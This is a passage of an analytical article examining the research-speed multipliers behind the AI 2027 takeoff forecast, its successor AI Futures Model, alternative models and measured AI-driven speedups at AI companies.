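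Other explanations are less damaging. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and sometimes judged topics outside their expertise. One model wrote all the proposals, and several rounds of filtering removed the weak ones, so many pairs may have been close in quality. People who have worked together for years also know far more about each other's judgement than they could learn in ten minutes.

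Even a perfect score on TASTE would not show that an AI could achieve 250x. The benchmark rewards agreement with humans, so an AI with much better taste than any human might score badly. Choosing perfectly between two proposals is also at most twice as good as choosing at random. If one proposal is worth ten units of progress and the other is worth one, tossing a coin yields 5.5 on average and choosing perfectly yields 10. To be ten times as useful as the best human, an SIAR would need to find experiments that the human would not have considered, or learn much more from the results.

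TastyBench, a 2025 benchmark that Baig and colleagues cite as related work, uses citations instead of human preferences. Its creators ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gathered citations in their first 15 months. They then gave AI models a summary of each paper's core idea and had them predict which of two papers would rank higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 all did about equally poorly. When Gemini could read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often discuss the results, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the citation ranking.

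Unlike TASTE's labels, citations come from later events. But they have the same problem as Shockley's publication counts, since a famous laboratory can attract citations for a mediocre idea. Neither benchmark measures how many times more progress a company would make with better taste, which is the number needed to derive the multipliers.

### A million times faster, and beyond

In the scenario, the multiplier keeps rising after ASI and reaches 1,000,000x by 2035. By the logic of the earlier steps, this would require research taste about nine gaps of 3.25x above the best human's. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that the multiplier has to level off somewhere. They put little effort into estimating where, because they think the story would be much the same if it stopped at 1,000x. Their best guess is that it would eventually go much higher.

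Kokotajlo and Lifland also say the multiplier may become infinite for some research. Just as humans have made discoveries that chimpanzees never could, AIs may eventually make discoveries that unaided humans would not make in any amount of time. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest reading 1,000,000x as a loose average over domains where the multiplier is 1,000x, higher, or infinite.

An ordinary average can't work this way, because a single infinite value makes it infinite. The figure is better read as a sign that the comparison with humans no longer works. This could happen well before 1,000,000x, because the forecast allows that humans might need a million years to get from an SIAR to an ASI. Its simulation still uses a multiplier of no more than 2,000 for that step, so the AIs would need at least 500 years. But if the step takes humans a million years because it is almost beyond them, an AI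 that can do it should have an advantage of far more than 2,000x.

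## How much of the one-year takeoff rests on the multipliers

Kokotajlo and Lifland's median guesses for how long each step would take with only humans doing the research add up to 118 years. They allow 4 years from the superhuman coder (SC) to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), 19 more to a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), and 95 more to artificial superintelligence (ASI). The multipliers shorten this to about a year. The forecast depends on large multipliers, but some of the four could be badly wrong without changing the result much.

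### Turning human-only years into calendar time

Lifland gave Filan a simplified example. If the next milestone would take a company three years with only human researchers, and AI makes research five times as fast, the company reaches it in three fifths of a year.

The simulation also allows for the AIs improving along the way. Kokotajlo and Lifland interpolate the multiplier exponentially, so each equal share of the human-only years raises it by the same factor. Halfway from an SC to an SAR, for example, it is √(5 × 25), or about 11x. If a step takes *H* human-only years and the multiplier rises from *a* to *b*, the calendar time is

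*T* = (*H*/*a*) × (1 − *a*/*b*) / ln(*b*/*a*)

For the first step this is (4/5) × (1 − 5/25) / ln 5, or 0.40 years.

| Step | Human-only years | Multiplier | Calculated time | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 | 5x to 25x | 0.40 years | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 25x to 250x | 0.30 years | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 | 250x to 2,000x | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |

These times are reconstructed from the median inputs, not taken from a rerun of the simulation. The first time estimate is a little high because it ignores the 15% chance that the first SC is already an SAR. Including that chance lowers the median to 0.33 years and gives a 90th percentile of 0.93 years, close to the published 0.95.

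For the second step, the formula turns the 80% interval for human-only years into 0.04 to 5.9 calendar years. The forecast lists 0.04 to 56, but the 56 probably has a misplaced decimal point, because the published date range for an SIAR ends in 2034, only seven years after the SC.

The three calculated times add up to just over ten months, which would put ASI in January 2028. The published median is April 2028. Medians of lopsided distributions don't generally add up, because a step that goes faster than expected can save only a few months, while one that goes slower can add years.

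### Changing the multipliers

The same formula shows how the total changes with other multipliers, if the human-only years stay the same.

| Change | Multipliers for SC, SAR, SIAR and ASI | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 25, 250, 2,000 | 0.9 years |
| Double all four | 10, 50, 500, 4,000 | 0.4 years |
| Halve all four | 2.5, 12.5, 125, 1,000 | 1.7 years |
| Lower only the SC's | 2, 25, 250, 2,000 | 1.2 years |
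| Lower the SC's to 2x and the SAR's to 18x, and scale the others to match | 2, 18, 180, 1,440 | 1.4 years |
| Cap at 250x | 5, 25, 250, 250 | 1.1 years |
| Cap at 25x | 5, 25, 25, 25 | 5 years |
| Hold at 5x | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 24 years |

The 2,000x multiplier has little effect on the length of the takeoff. Replacing it with 250x adds less than three months, because research at 250x is already fast enough to do 95 human-only years of work in 0.38 years. The range guessed for the size of the last jump gives ASI multipliers from 500x to almost 8 billion, but the total varies by only about three months across that range. Kokotajlo and Lifland are therefore right that a plateau at 1,000x would leave the story much the same, since it would lengthen the takeoff by only about two and a half weeks.

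The SC's 5x multiplier matters somewhat more. Lowering it to 2x, roughly its value if the factors the authors list are consistently too high, adds four months. The delay is limited because the multiplier still climbs to 25x by the end of the step.

The one-year takeoff depends most on the multiplier rising from 25x to 250x. If the multiplier stopped at 25x, the takeoff would last about five years, with nearly four of them between SIAR and ASI. The rise depends on the eight friends' estimate of the gap in research taste. The takeoff would still take less than two years if the gap were somewhat smaller than they thought, but not if better taste stopped speeding up research soon after AIs passed the best humans.

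The 5 and 24 years are too long to be forecasts of what would happen with lower multipliers, because they leave out growth in training and experiment compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland list this growth among the things they didn't have time to model. Leaving it out makes little difference over ten months, but over five years a company would buy many more chips, so AI would reach each milestone sooner.

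The one-year takeoff also depends heavily on how the multiplier is interpolated between milestones. If the multiplier stayed constant until each new milestone, the steps would take 0.8, 0.76 and 0.38 years, or 1.9 years in total. If it rose linearly instead of exponentially, the total would be about 0.6 years. Some improvement during each step is very likely, since companies update their models often. But Kokotajlo and Lifland mention the exponential form only in a footnote and don't explain why they chose it.

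### The uncertainty missing from the date ranges

The simulation uses the same four multipliers in every run, which Kokotajlo and Lifland list as a limitation. The published 80% ranges for the dates therefore assume that the multipliers are exactly right. These ranges run from March 2027 to March 2028 for an SAR, from May 2027 to 2034 for an SIAR, and from June 2027 to beyond 2100 for ASI.

The omission affects the first range most. The estimate of the SAR's multiplier from Forethought's interviews had a 90% interval of 5x to 112x. If the multipliers are all this uncertain and are all too high or too low by the same factor, the 90th percentile for the first step rises from about 11 months to about 19, which moves the late end of the SAR's range from early to late 2028.

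The later ranges change less because the human-only years are already very uncertain. In the second step, the top of the 80% interval for human-only years is about 165 times the bottom. Adding the same uncertainty about the multipliers increases this ratio to about 285.

This calculation assumes the multipliers are as likely to be too low as too high. If they are too high on average, the median dates are too early.

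Forecasts from FutureSearch are some evidence that the multipliers are too high. Three of its forecasters estimated how long the step from SAR to SIAR would take, assuming an SAR arrives in 2027. Their combined forecast was 11.5 years of human-only research, completed in one calendar year with AI's help, which implies an average speedup of about 12x. Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates of 19 human-only years and 0.3 calendar years imply about 64x. The forecasters thus expected the step to need less research, but they also expected AI to speed up that research much less.

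The ratio of the two medians is a crude measure and comes from only three people, but it is the closest thing in the forecast to an outside opinion on the larger multipliers.

AI 2027 says in a note that the pace of 2027 is roughly its authors' median guess and that events could plausibly go up to about five times slower or faster. Slowing the takeoff fivefold through the multipliers alone would require values of 1, 5, 50 and 400, which means the SC would provide no speedup.

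### The human-only years are rougher still

Lifland told Filan that the estimates of human-only years were "a bit more rough" than the multipliers. He thought the method's biggest weakness was that it is hard to know how to ask anyone for those estimates. Even researchers who can imagine having a tenth of their chips would struggle to say how many years it would take to improve on a superhuman coder without its help.

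For the first step, Kokotajlo and Lifland consider what an SC might lack:

| Situation | Probability | Human-only years |
|---|---|---|
| The first SC is already an SAR, or very close to one | 15% | 0 |
| It needs new training environments that take no more compute | 25% | 2 (1 to 4) |
| It needs new training environments that take much more compute | 30% | 5 (2 to 15) |
| It needs a scientific advance, such as learning from less data | 30% | 5 (2 to 15) |

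They estimate years rather than decades for the last case because many similar barriers fell in the past decade. Their example is game-playing AI, which progressed from AlphaGo to the far more data-efficient EfficientZero.

The other two steps depend heavily on Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess about how long humans would need to reach an SAR. They suppose that, when AI first matches OpenBrain's median researcher, the company has accumulated research worth 10 years at the 2025 pace. They guess that humans would need another 5 years to reach an SAR, which multiplies the total by 1.5, to 15 years. The jump from SAR to SIAR is twice as large on a logarithmic scale, so the total must grow by a further factor of 1.5², to almost 34 years, which adds 19 human-only years. Applying the same rule to another one and a half jumps gives about 80 more years from SIAR to ASI, compared with the simulation's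 median of 95.

If the 5-year guess were 10 years instead, the second step would take 60 human-only years and the third about 560. The takeoff would then last about 2.3 years, so doubling this one guess lengthens the takeoff more than halving all four multipliers does.

The guess also depends partly on the multipliers. Kokotajlo and Lifland get 5 years by adding the time between matching the median researcher and building the SC to their 4 years from SC to SAR. They estimate that time at zero to three calendar months, which they convert into "approximately 0-3" human-only years using the SC's 5x multiplier. Three months at 5x is 15 months rather than three years, but correcting this would lower the 19 years only slightly.

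A larger disagreement concerns *r*, the measure of returns to research effort. The guess of 5 years implies an *r* of about 4. Tom Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022, and by the time of AI 2027 he had lowered it to 1.2. Using each value in Kokotajlo and Lifland's own method gives very different times for the second step, even with their multipliers of 25x and 250x:

| Value of *r* | Human-only years from SAR to SIAR | Calendar time |
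|---|---|---|
| 4 (Kokotajlo and Lifland's median) | 19 | 0.3 years |
| 2.3 (their example with 10 years instead of 5) | 60 | 0.9 years |
| 2 (Davidson in 2022) | 89 | 1.4 years |
| 1.2 (Davidson's later estimate) | 520 | 8 years |

Kokotajlo and Lifland think Davidson's estimates are too low because he mainly measures how much less compute new algorithms need to match old performance. They argue that this misses abilities the old algorithms could not have reached with any realistic amount of compute. Davidson doubles his estimate to allow for such abilities, but they don't think that is enough. They also say an *r* of 2 is within their range of uncertainty. In this calculation, changing *r* to 2 would by itself make the second step more than four times as long.

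### Which came first, the forecast or the story

According to Kokotajlo, the authors worked on the scenario and the supplements in parallel, rather than running the forecast first and then writing a story to match. He says they went back and forth between the two for months while their views changed.

He and Lifland later tried to reconstruct how their forecasting work had influenced the scenario. The compute forecast went directly into it. For takeoff, they had used a simplified version of Davidson's model in an early practice scenario, which they mostly scrapped. Their later takeoff modelling helped them choose the milestones and the multiplier for each. They couldn't remember how much it had also changed the scenario's pace, though they thought an early, crude version might have changed it significantly. They were still working on the takeoff model at the last minute and used it mostly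 as a sanity check.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that designed the AI 2027 website, described the timelines forecast as a "semi-random methodology" that "vaguely informed the main scenario". He compared it to the rough calculation a blogger makes halfway through a post to check that an idea isn't completely crazy. Another commenter argued that the supplements hadn't generated the story in any meaningful sense.

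Kokotajlo said this stronger claim was false. He called Habryka's description "somewhat accurate" but thought it understated the supplements' role. Habryka suspected that if the authors disagreed with him, they were confused about where their own beliefs came from.

According to Kokotajlo, the modelling helped set the multipliers, but the authors already had a fast takeoff in mind and checked that the model allowed it. The one-year result is therefore weak evidence for the scenario's pace, since they could adjust the multipliers and the takeoff's length until the two looked reasonable together.

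### The multipliers in the story

The scenario's multipliers mostly fit the forecast's, though the text gives none after September.

| Month in 2027 | AI in the story | Story's multiplier | Forecast's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Agent-2, which still needs human managers | 3x | Before the forecast begins |
| March | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4x | 5x |
| June | Many copies of Agent-3 | 10x | Between 5x and 25x |
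| August | SAR milestone | 25x | 25x |
| September | Agent-4, better at AI research than any human | About 50x | Between 25x and 250x |
| November | Agent-5, an SIAR | None | 250x |
| December | ASI milestone | None | 2,000x |

In a footnote, the AI Futures Project calls the 4x multiplier an uncertain best guess based on the reasoning in the takeoff supplement, but the supplement gives 5x. A similar footnote cites the supplement for Agent-4's 50x, but the supplement has no estimate for an AI between a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR). In the title of the September chapter, Agent-4 is "the Superhuman AI Researcher", for which the supplement gives 25x, although the scenario's list of milestones dates the first SAR to August.

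AI 2027 describes Agent-5 in November as twice as far beyond the best human genius as that genius is beyond a typical OpenBrain scientist. This almost exactly matches the definition of a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), so the forecast's 250x multiplier would apply.

Running the conversion formula backwards gives the amount of research OpenBrain completes in each step of the story. With multipliers rising from 4x in March to 10x in June and 25x in August, OpenBrain completes about 4.1 human-only years of research, compared with the forecast's 4. If the multiplier then reaches 50x in September and 250x in November, it completes about 20 more, compared with 19. Between November and December, it completes only about 50 of the 95 years that the forecast requires for ASI. The dates are accurate only to the month, but the last step still looks too short for the research it requires.

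The forecast's median date for ASI is four months later than the scenario's date. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that they kept adjusting their forecasts after fixing the order and timing of events in the scenario. Given their uncertainty, they find the scenario's dates nearly as plausible as their medians.

In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that he and others on the team expected a later start and slower automation than the scenario depicts. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because the date "would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th percentile fast scenario, meaning that AI progresses faster in it than in about four out of five possible futures.

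## How the authors replaced these values in December 2025

In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland, with Brendan Halstead and Alex Kastner, replaced both AI 2027 supplements with a single simulation, the AI Futures Model. It continuously recalculates the speedup from how much coding the AIs can do, their research taste and the company's chips, rather than assigning a multiplier to each milestone. It also lets the company's compute grow during takeoff, which the old forecast did not.

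The AI Futures Project also changed the milestones. The first is now the automated coder (AC), an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. Unlike the superhuman coder, it doesn't need 30-fold advantages in speed and numbers. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) no longer needs them either, and only has to qualify as an AC and match the best human's research taste. The old multipliers of 5x and 25x therefore have no exact equivalents.

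### How the model calculates a speedup

The model divides coding into many tasks. As AIs improve, they can do more of these tasks, and people concentrate on the rest. Doing more of one task only weakly makes up for doing less of another, so a few hard-to-automate tasks can limit overall progress, much as in Amdahl's law. The model also takes roughly the square root of the total coding labour, because people working side by side get in each other's way. Multiplying the number of coders by a hundred therefore has about the same effect as making the existing coders ten times as fast.

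Coding labour and compute together determine experiment throughput, the rate at which the company gets through experiments:

*X* = [α × *K*^ρ + (1 − α) × *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*X* is throughput and *L* is coding labour after the square root, both relative to today. *K* is experiment compute relative to today, raised to the power 0.65 because extra chips bring diminishing returns. The weight α sets how much compute matters compared with coding. The parameter ρ measures how easily compute or coding labour can make up for a shortage of the other. Its median value is about −0.155, which gives an elasticity of substitution of 0.87, slightly below the value of 1 implied by AI 2027's rule for scarce compute. With an elasticity below 1, throughput has a ceiling however much coding labour the company has.

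Research taste then multiplies throughput to give research effort:

*R* = *T* × *X*

Doubling taste *T* doubles research effort *R*, but the ceiling on throughput limits the gains from extra coding. Lifland therefore expects any very fast takeoff to come mostly from taste.

The final formula converts research effort into better software:

growth rate of *S* = *R* / *S*^β

*S* is software efficiency, or how much capability the company gets from a given amount of training compute. As *S* rises, the same effort produces slower growth, and β sets how quickly growth slows. Lifland's median inputs imply a β of 0.315, which means the company must roughly double all the research it has ever done to make its software ten times as efficient.

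Better software makes the AIs more capable, so they can automate more coding and their taste improves, and the calculation repeats. The multiplier at any moment is the research effort with AI divided by the effort of the human staff alone. Both efforts are applied to the same software, so *S*^β cancels out and diminishing returns don't affect the multiplier.

### What happened to the old inputs

| Input | AI 2027 | AI Futures Model | Basis of the new value |
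|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in taste between median and top researchers | 3.25x | 3.7x | Mostly surveys |
| Research speed with a tenth of the compute | 0.4x | About 0.36x, calculated from the values above | Estimates for hypothetical cases |
| Speedup from coding | 5x for a superhuman coder | Ceiling of about 15x with unlimited coding | Estimates for hypothetical cases |
| How quickly AIs gain taste | Implied by the human-only years | A separate input | AI progress in other fields |
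| How quickly research gets harder | Derived from a guess about human-only years | β | Past software progress |

The model assumes that taste is lognormally distributed among human researchers. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. Lifland told Filan that the authors estimated this gap mostly by asking people. The survey of taste he cites to defend the new model had 12 respondents, compared with eight in AI 2027's survey of friends.

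The 15x ceiling is Lifland's recollection of what the model predicts if coding labour becomes unlimited while taste and compute stay the same. In a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, METR researcher Thomas Kwa summarised the model after visiting its authors and gave their 90% interval for the ceiling as 2x to 201x. The interval's geometric midpoint is 20x, so Lifland's recollection is plausible, but the interval is very wide.

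The throughput formula shows what the ceiling means for a superhuman coder. If coding becomes 100 times faster, as Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed, and chips and taste stay the same, the speedups are:

| Ceiling with unlimited coding | Speedup with coding 100 times faster |
|---|---|
| 2x | 1.4x |
| 15x | 3.5x |
| 201x | 8.8x |

AI 2027's 5x is within this range but above the central value. With the 15x ceiling, the company would also need about 1.4 times its usual taste to reach 5x. So the new formula gives no strong reason to abandon the old guess and leaves about as much uncertainty as before.

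Surveys and judgement still determine most of the inputs that correspond to the old multipliers. The authors rely more on historical data to estimate how quickly AIs move from one milestone to the next. They estimate β by starting their simulation in the 2010s and matching the software progress that followed. They also assume that research taste will improve at a pace similar to that at which AIs went from ordinary to top human performance in other fields.

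This is better than guessing how many years people would need to build an AI far more capable than themselves. But it depends on research taste resembling the abilities AIs have already acquired, many of which are easier to practise and score than choosing AI experiments. Progress through the range of human ability also gives little evidence about progress beyond it.

### The errors were in the timelines forecast

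The authors found several problems in the supplement that predicted when a superhuman coder would arrive. Lifland credits two outside critics, Peter Johnson and the pseudonymous titotal, with pointing out some of them.

The largest problem was in how much the old timelines model expected AIs to speed up research before they became superhuman coders. The model ignored diminishing returns and also gave these intermediate AIs multipliers that were too high. An AI halfway to a superhuman coder, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, got half of the superhuman coder's speedup on a logarithmic scale. For example, if the superhuman coder's multiplier was 5x, the halfway AI's was 2.2x. The new model predicts much smaller speedups for such AIs. The AI Futures Project attributes half of the difference to a bug in the interpolation and the rest to an optimistic choice of method.

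With median inputs, the predicted date of a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The authors attribute about two of those five years to smaller speedups from the earlier AIs. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added about one year, and including experiment compute as an input added about another. The remaining year came from new estimates, mostly of how quickly AIs are learning to do longer coding tasks.

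None of this directly lowers the multipliers of 5x, 25x, 250x and 2,000x. Lifland told Filan that the takeoff forecast could simply divide human-only years by the multiplier. He said this was "comparing like to like" because the human-only years already include the growing difficulty of the research, which the AIs also face.

The argument is sound, and the new formula supports it, since *S*^β cancels out of the multiplier. But it justifies only the conversion into calendar time, so the human-only years could still be far too low. The takeoff forecast also raised its multipliers exponentially between milestones, so it may somewhat overestimate the speedup from intermediate AIs, as the timelines model did, although the authors list the bug only for the timelines model. In the worst case, where the multipliers don't rise at all between milestones, the takeoff would take a year longer.

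### Why the new takeoff is slower

In AI 2027's takeoff model, each doubling of the multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. To test whether the new model has the same feedback, the authors consider a company that has automated all its research and gets no more chips or coding labour, so only its AIs' taste improves. If the doublings still get faster, they call the result a taste-only singularity.

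Whether this happens depends on β and on a second quantity, *m*, the number of times taste doubles when software efficiency doubles. Better taste speeds up research, but research also gets harder. The ratio between the lengths of successive doublings is

*b* = 2^(β/*m* − 1)

If *m* is greater than β, *b* is below 1 and progress accelerates. In Lifland's median case *m* is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so *b* is 1.2. Each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so taste alone doesn't produce an explosion.

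The inputs are uncertain enough that doublings accelerate in 38% of the simulations. In 17% of all simulations, they accelerate at least as strongly as in AI 2027. More chips and better coding also speed up takeoff in the full model, so takeoff can still be fairly fast when *b* is slightly above 1.

The new result is slower mostly because taste improves more slowly, according to the AI Futures Project. The new gap in taste is 3.7x, larger than the 3.25x behind the 250x multiplier, so it does not explain the slower result. The project also considers its new β fairly favourable to fast progress.

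AI 2027 assumed that the company's accumulated research had to grow by a factor of 2.25 to get from SAR to a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR). In the new model, an SIAR is two taste gaps above the best human, so it has 3.7², or 13.7, times the best human's taste. If better software alone provided that gain, the accumulated research would have to grow by a factor of 13.7^(0.315/0.248), or about 28. In practice, bigger training runs would provide part of the gain, but an SIAR is clearly much further beyond SAR than AI 2027 assumed.

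With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance that ASI arrives within a year of an automated coder and a 43% chance that it arrives within three years. He raises these to 30% and 60% in his overall forecast, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which could matter a lot if takeoff lasts more than a year. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) repeats his view that these omissions make the model's takeoff too slow.

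Kwa reports that the median simulation takes five years to get from an automated coder to ASI, whereas after adjustment Lifland's overall median was two years and Kokotajlo's was a year and a half. The authors' headline forecasts therefore still depend heavily on judgement applied after the model has run. Kokotajlo wrote in December that he trusted the model less for takeoff than for timelines, and that working out how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about particular inputs.

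### Would nine standard deviations mean 50 times better ideas?

In the model, each standard deviation of taste multiplies the value of a researcher's experiments by the same factor, even far beyond the human range. Kwa pointed out in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that an AI nine standard deviations above the human median would then have about 50 times the median researcher's taste (3.7^(9/3)). He had no idea whether such an AI could find research ideas 50 times better.

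This is almost exactly the model's description of an SIAR. If a company's best researcher is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, an SIAR is 9.3 above it. Kwa's doubt therefore applies to the same extrapolation that produced the 250x multiplier.

Lifland replied that Kwa's summary had left out the full model's limits on taste, which eventually make taste grow more slowly than this rule implies. He thought the rule was a good approximation around the human range and cited the 12-person survey. The authors used the survey answers to calculate how much taste rises per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top researcher, then divided this by the rise per standard deviation between the median and the top researcher. A ratio of 1 means that the gains don't shrink near the top. The median ratio was 1.01 if the top researcher was the best of 1,000 people, and 0.95 if the best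 of 100. Lifland told readers to take these results with "a huge grain of salt".

Even a perfect survey of this kind would be weak evidence about taste at nine standard deviations, because all its respondents were judging people. If each standard deviation beyond the best human were worth half as much on a logarithmic scale, an SIAR would have 3.7 times the best human's taste instead of 13.7 times. If only taste were improving, each doubling would then take almost three times as long as the last, instead of 1.2 times as long.

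Kwa also questioned how the model combines researchers' taste. It uses the average across the company, and AIs replace everyone they are better than. But a few excellent researchers can set the direction for everybody else, so they probably contribute more than an average reflects. If they already guide the whole company, replacing the rest with equally good AIs adds less than the model predicts. Lifland said the authors had meant to try another way of combining taste but didn't get to it in time.

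Another objection is that the throughput formula may underestimate takeoff speed, because it relies on estimates of what human researchers would do with more compute or unlimited coding. Very capable AIs might find ways to run experiments with less compute, or coordinate better than people do. Lifland agreed that the model should ideally apply different penalties to large numbers of AIs and large numbers of humans.

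### Too many parameters, and a simpler alternative

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Kwa built an alternative with eight for METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He was especially concerned about the larger model's use of time horizons, which are the lengths of coding tasks AIs can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Changing only the assumption about whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

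The same assumption also affects takeoff. When Kwa varied it, the time from an automated coder to ASI rose from 2.7 years to more than four. Another commenter changed other time-horizon inputs so that the automated coder arrived at about the same late date, and takeoff again took about four years. The commenter guessed that the delay mattered mainly because compute grows more slowly in later years. Unlike in the old forecast, an error in the date of automated coding can therefore cause an error in the length of takeoff.

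Kwa's simpler model assumes that AIs never fully automate AI research and that automated tasks can't substitute for the remaining ones. Automating 99% of the work makes human labour 100 times as productive. Kwa gives labour an exponent of roughly 0.1 to 0.35, so with the same chips, this 100-fold increase speeds up software progress by only 1.6x to 5x. AI 2027's multiplier for automating coding alone is at the top of that range.

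METR describes these assumptions as deliberately conservative, but research output still grows 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035 in most of Kwa's simulations, because chips and staff increase and automation continues past 99%. His model has no separate measure of taste, so he uses it to predict when research becomes automated, not how quickly superintelligence follows. The model is evidence for a low first multiplier, but it can't be used to test the 250x or 2,000x multipliers.

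### Takeoff estimates in 2026

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Its takeoff forecasts barely changed, though small revisions made Kokotajlo's slightly faster.

The August update made larger changes to the takeoff model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added the time needed to retrain a model before it can benefit from new algorithms. This delay applies however good the algorithms are, so including it makes takeoff somewhat slower and a very fast takeoff less likely.

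At the same time, Lifland raised his estimate of the taste gap from 3.7x to 4x and assumed that AI taste would improve about 10% faster. He based both changes on an evaluation by P-Zero Research, which tests AIs' research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. In preliminary results, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched expert humans on those tasks. The evaluation was not yet public when the authors used it, so readers could not check how well the tasks represented the choices researchers make at AI companies.

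These changes bring Lifland's median case close to the threshold for a taste-only singularity. The effect can be estimated by assuming that β stays at 0.315 and that *m* rises in proportion to both the taste slope (the model's measure of how quickly AIs gain taste) and the logarithm of the taste gap:

| Forecaster | Taste gap | Taste slope | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
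| Lifland, before August | 3.7x | 2.1 | 20% longer |
| Lifland, August | 4x | 2.3 | 7% longer |
| Halstead, August | 4.35x | 2.69 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo, August | 4x | 3 | 11% shorter |

These reconstructions use median inputs and leave out retraining. They suggest that the authors disagree about whether taste alone would make progress accelerate, mainly because they expect AI taste to improve at different speeds. Even Kokotajlo's acceleration is much weaker than AI 2027's, in which each doubling took about 30% less time than the last.

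All three forecasters adjust the new model's output. Kokotajlo and Lifland make takeoff faster, and Lifland again cites the automation of hardware and the wider economy. For a similar reason, Halstead caps takeoff at two, five or ten years in most of his simulations. His takeoff ends when AIs match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a lower bar than ASI. He also gives each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum takeoff, to allow for unknown steps that can't be rushed. The AI Futures Project notes that the retraining delay was one such step before the authors thought of it.

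Lifland's most recently stated median for the time from an automated coder to superintelligence is two years, which he gave in the interview with Filan, recorded before the April update. His 80th percentile was about ten years or a bit more. For the shorter step to AIs that match top experts, his median was 1.25 years. As of late November 2026, the AI Futures Project's latest published forecasts were from August. Those forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, so a government-imposed slowdown would add to these times.

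## What speedups have been measured at AI companies

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 4 with the first superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027. Real AI companies now use AI heavily in their own research, so these early values can be checked, but most published figures measure something other than the multiplier.

| What people measure | Why it differs from the progress multiplier |
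|---|---|
| Code produced | AI may write more lines than a job needs, or programs that nobody would have bothered to write before |
| Time saved on tasks | The tasks are only part of a researcher's job, and people take on different tasks once they have AI |
| A researcher's total output | Progress also depends on compute for experiments |
| Pace of AI progress | About half of it comes from more compute, which the multiplier excludes |

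Only the last of these, restricted to software, matches the multiplier. The others usually give larger numbers.

### Time saved on tasks

The best-known measurement of time saved is a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could do with AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. METR also gave some of the tasks to an AI agent working alone. The agent's code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed manual review.

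That result applies to the AI tools of early 2025. METR (2026) recruited ten of the original developers and 47 new ones for a second trial, which began in August 2025. With AI, the original developers completed tasks in 18% less time (a 1.2x speedup) and the new developers in 4% less (1.04x). Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown.

The true speedups were probably larger, because many developers now refuse to work without AI. Some declined to join the study, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged people further. METR considers the new data only very weak evidence of how much the speedup has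 grown, and is changing the study's design.

Neither trial took place at an AI company, so they matter here mainly as a warning about self-reports. The same warning applies to METR's survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, which asked about the value of their work as well as their speed. Asked the same question about each date, the median respondent estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. The first trial, which was under way in March 2025, found that AI slowed developers down. The survey covered a different group, and AI could make work more valuable without making it faster, but respondents may well have remembered the early tools as more useful than they were.

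Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. Their median estimate in March 2026 was that AI had multiplied their output by 4, according to Kwa. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that informal estimates had reached about 12x by the autumn. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and question framing. METR also suspects that employees estimate how long their current tasks would have taken by hand, which exaggerates the gain if they would never have done some of those tasks by hand.

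### From lines of code to research output

Code is easier to count than value. Anthropic's report that its engineers each produce eight times as much code per day compares the second quarter of 2026 with the years 2021 to 2024. In a note from July 2026, Kwa estimates how much more research this allows them to do:

*U* = *M*^β

*U* is the increase in a researcher's total output, *M* is the increase in code, and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If that share was one half, *U* is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

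The formula treats research output as the product of coding and other work, each raised to the power of its share of time. Doubling both doubles the output, while doubling only the code raises it by a factor of √2. The calculation also assumes that AI helps only with code, that a line of code is worth as much as before, and that researchers divide their time to get the most research done.

How easily coding can replace other work hardly affects this estimate, though it made a large difference to the estimates for a superhuman coder. If coding is a poor substitute, researchers respond to faster coding by spending more of their time on other work. With an elasticity of 0.5, they would now spend only 17% of their time coding, so they would have to code 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code, and their total output would be 2.75x. With an elasticity of 3, they would spend 95% of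 their time coding and would need to be only 4.2 times as fast, for a total output of 3.07x. Code output already reflects changes in how people divide their time, so it is a better starting point than coding speed.

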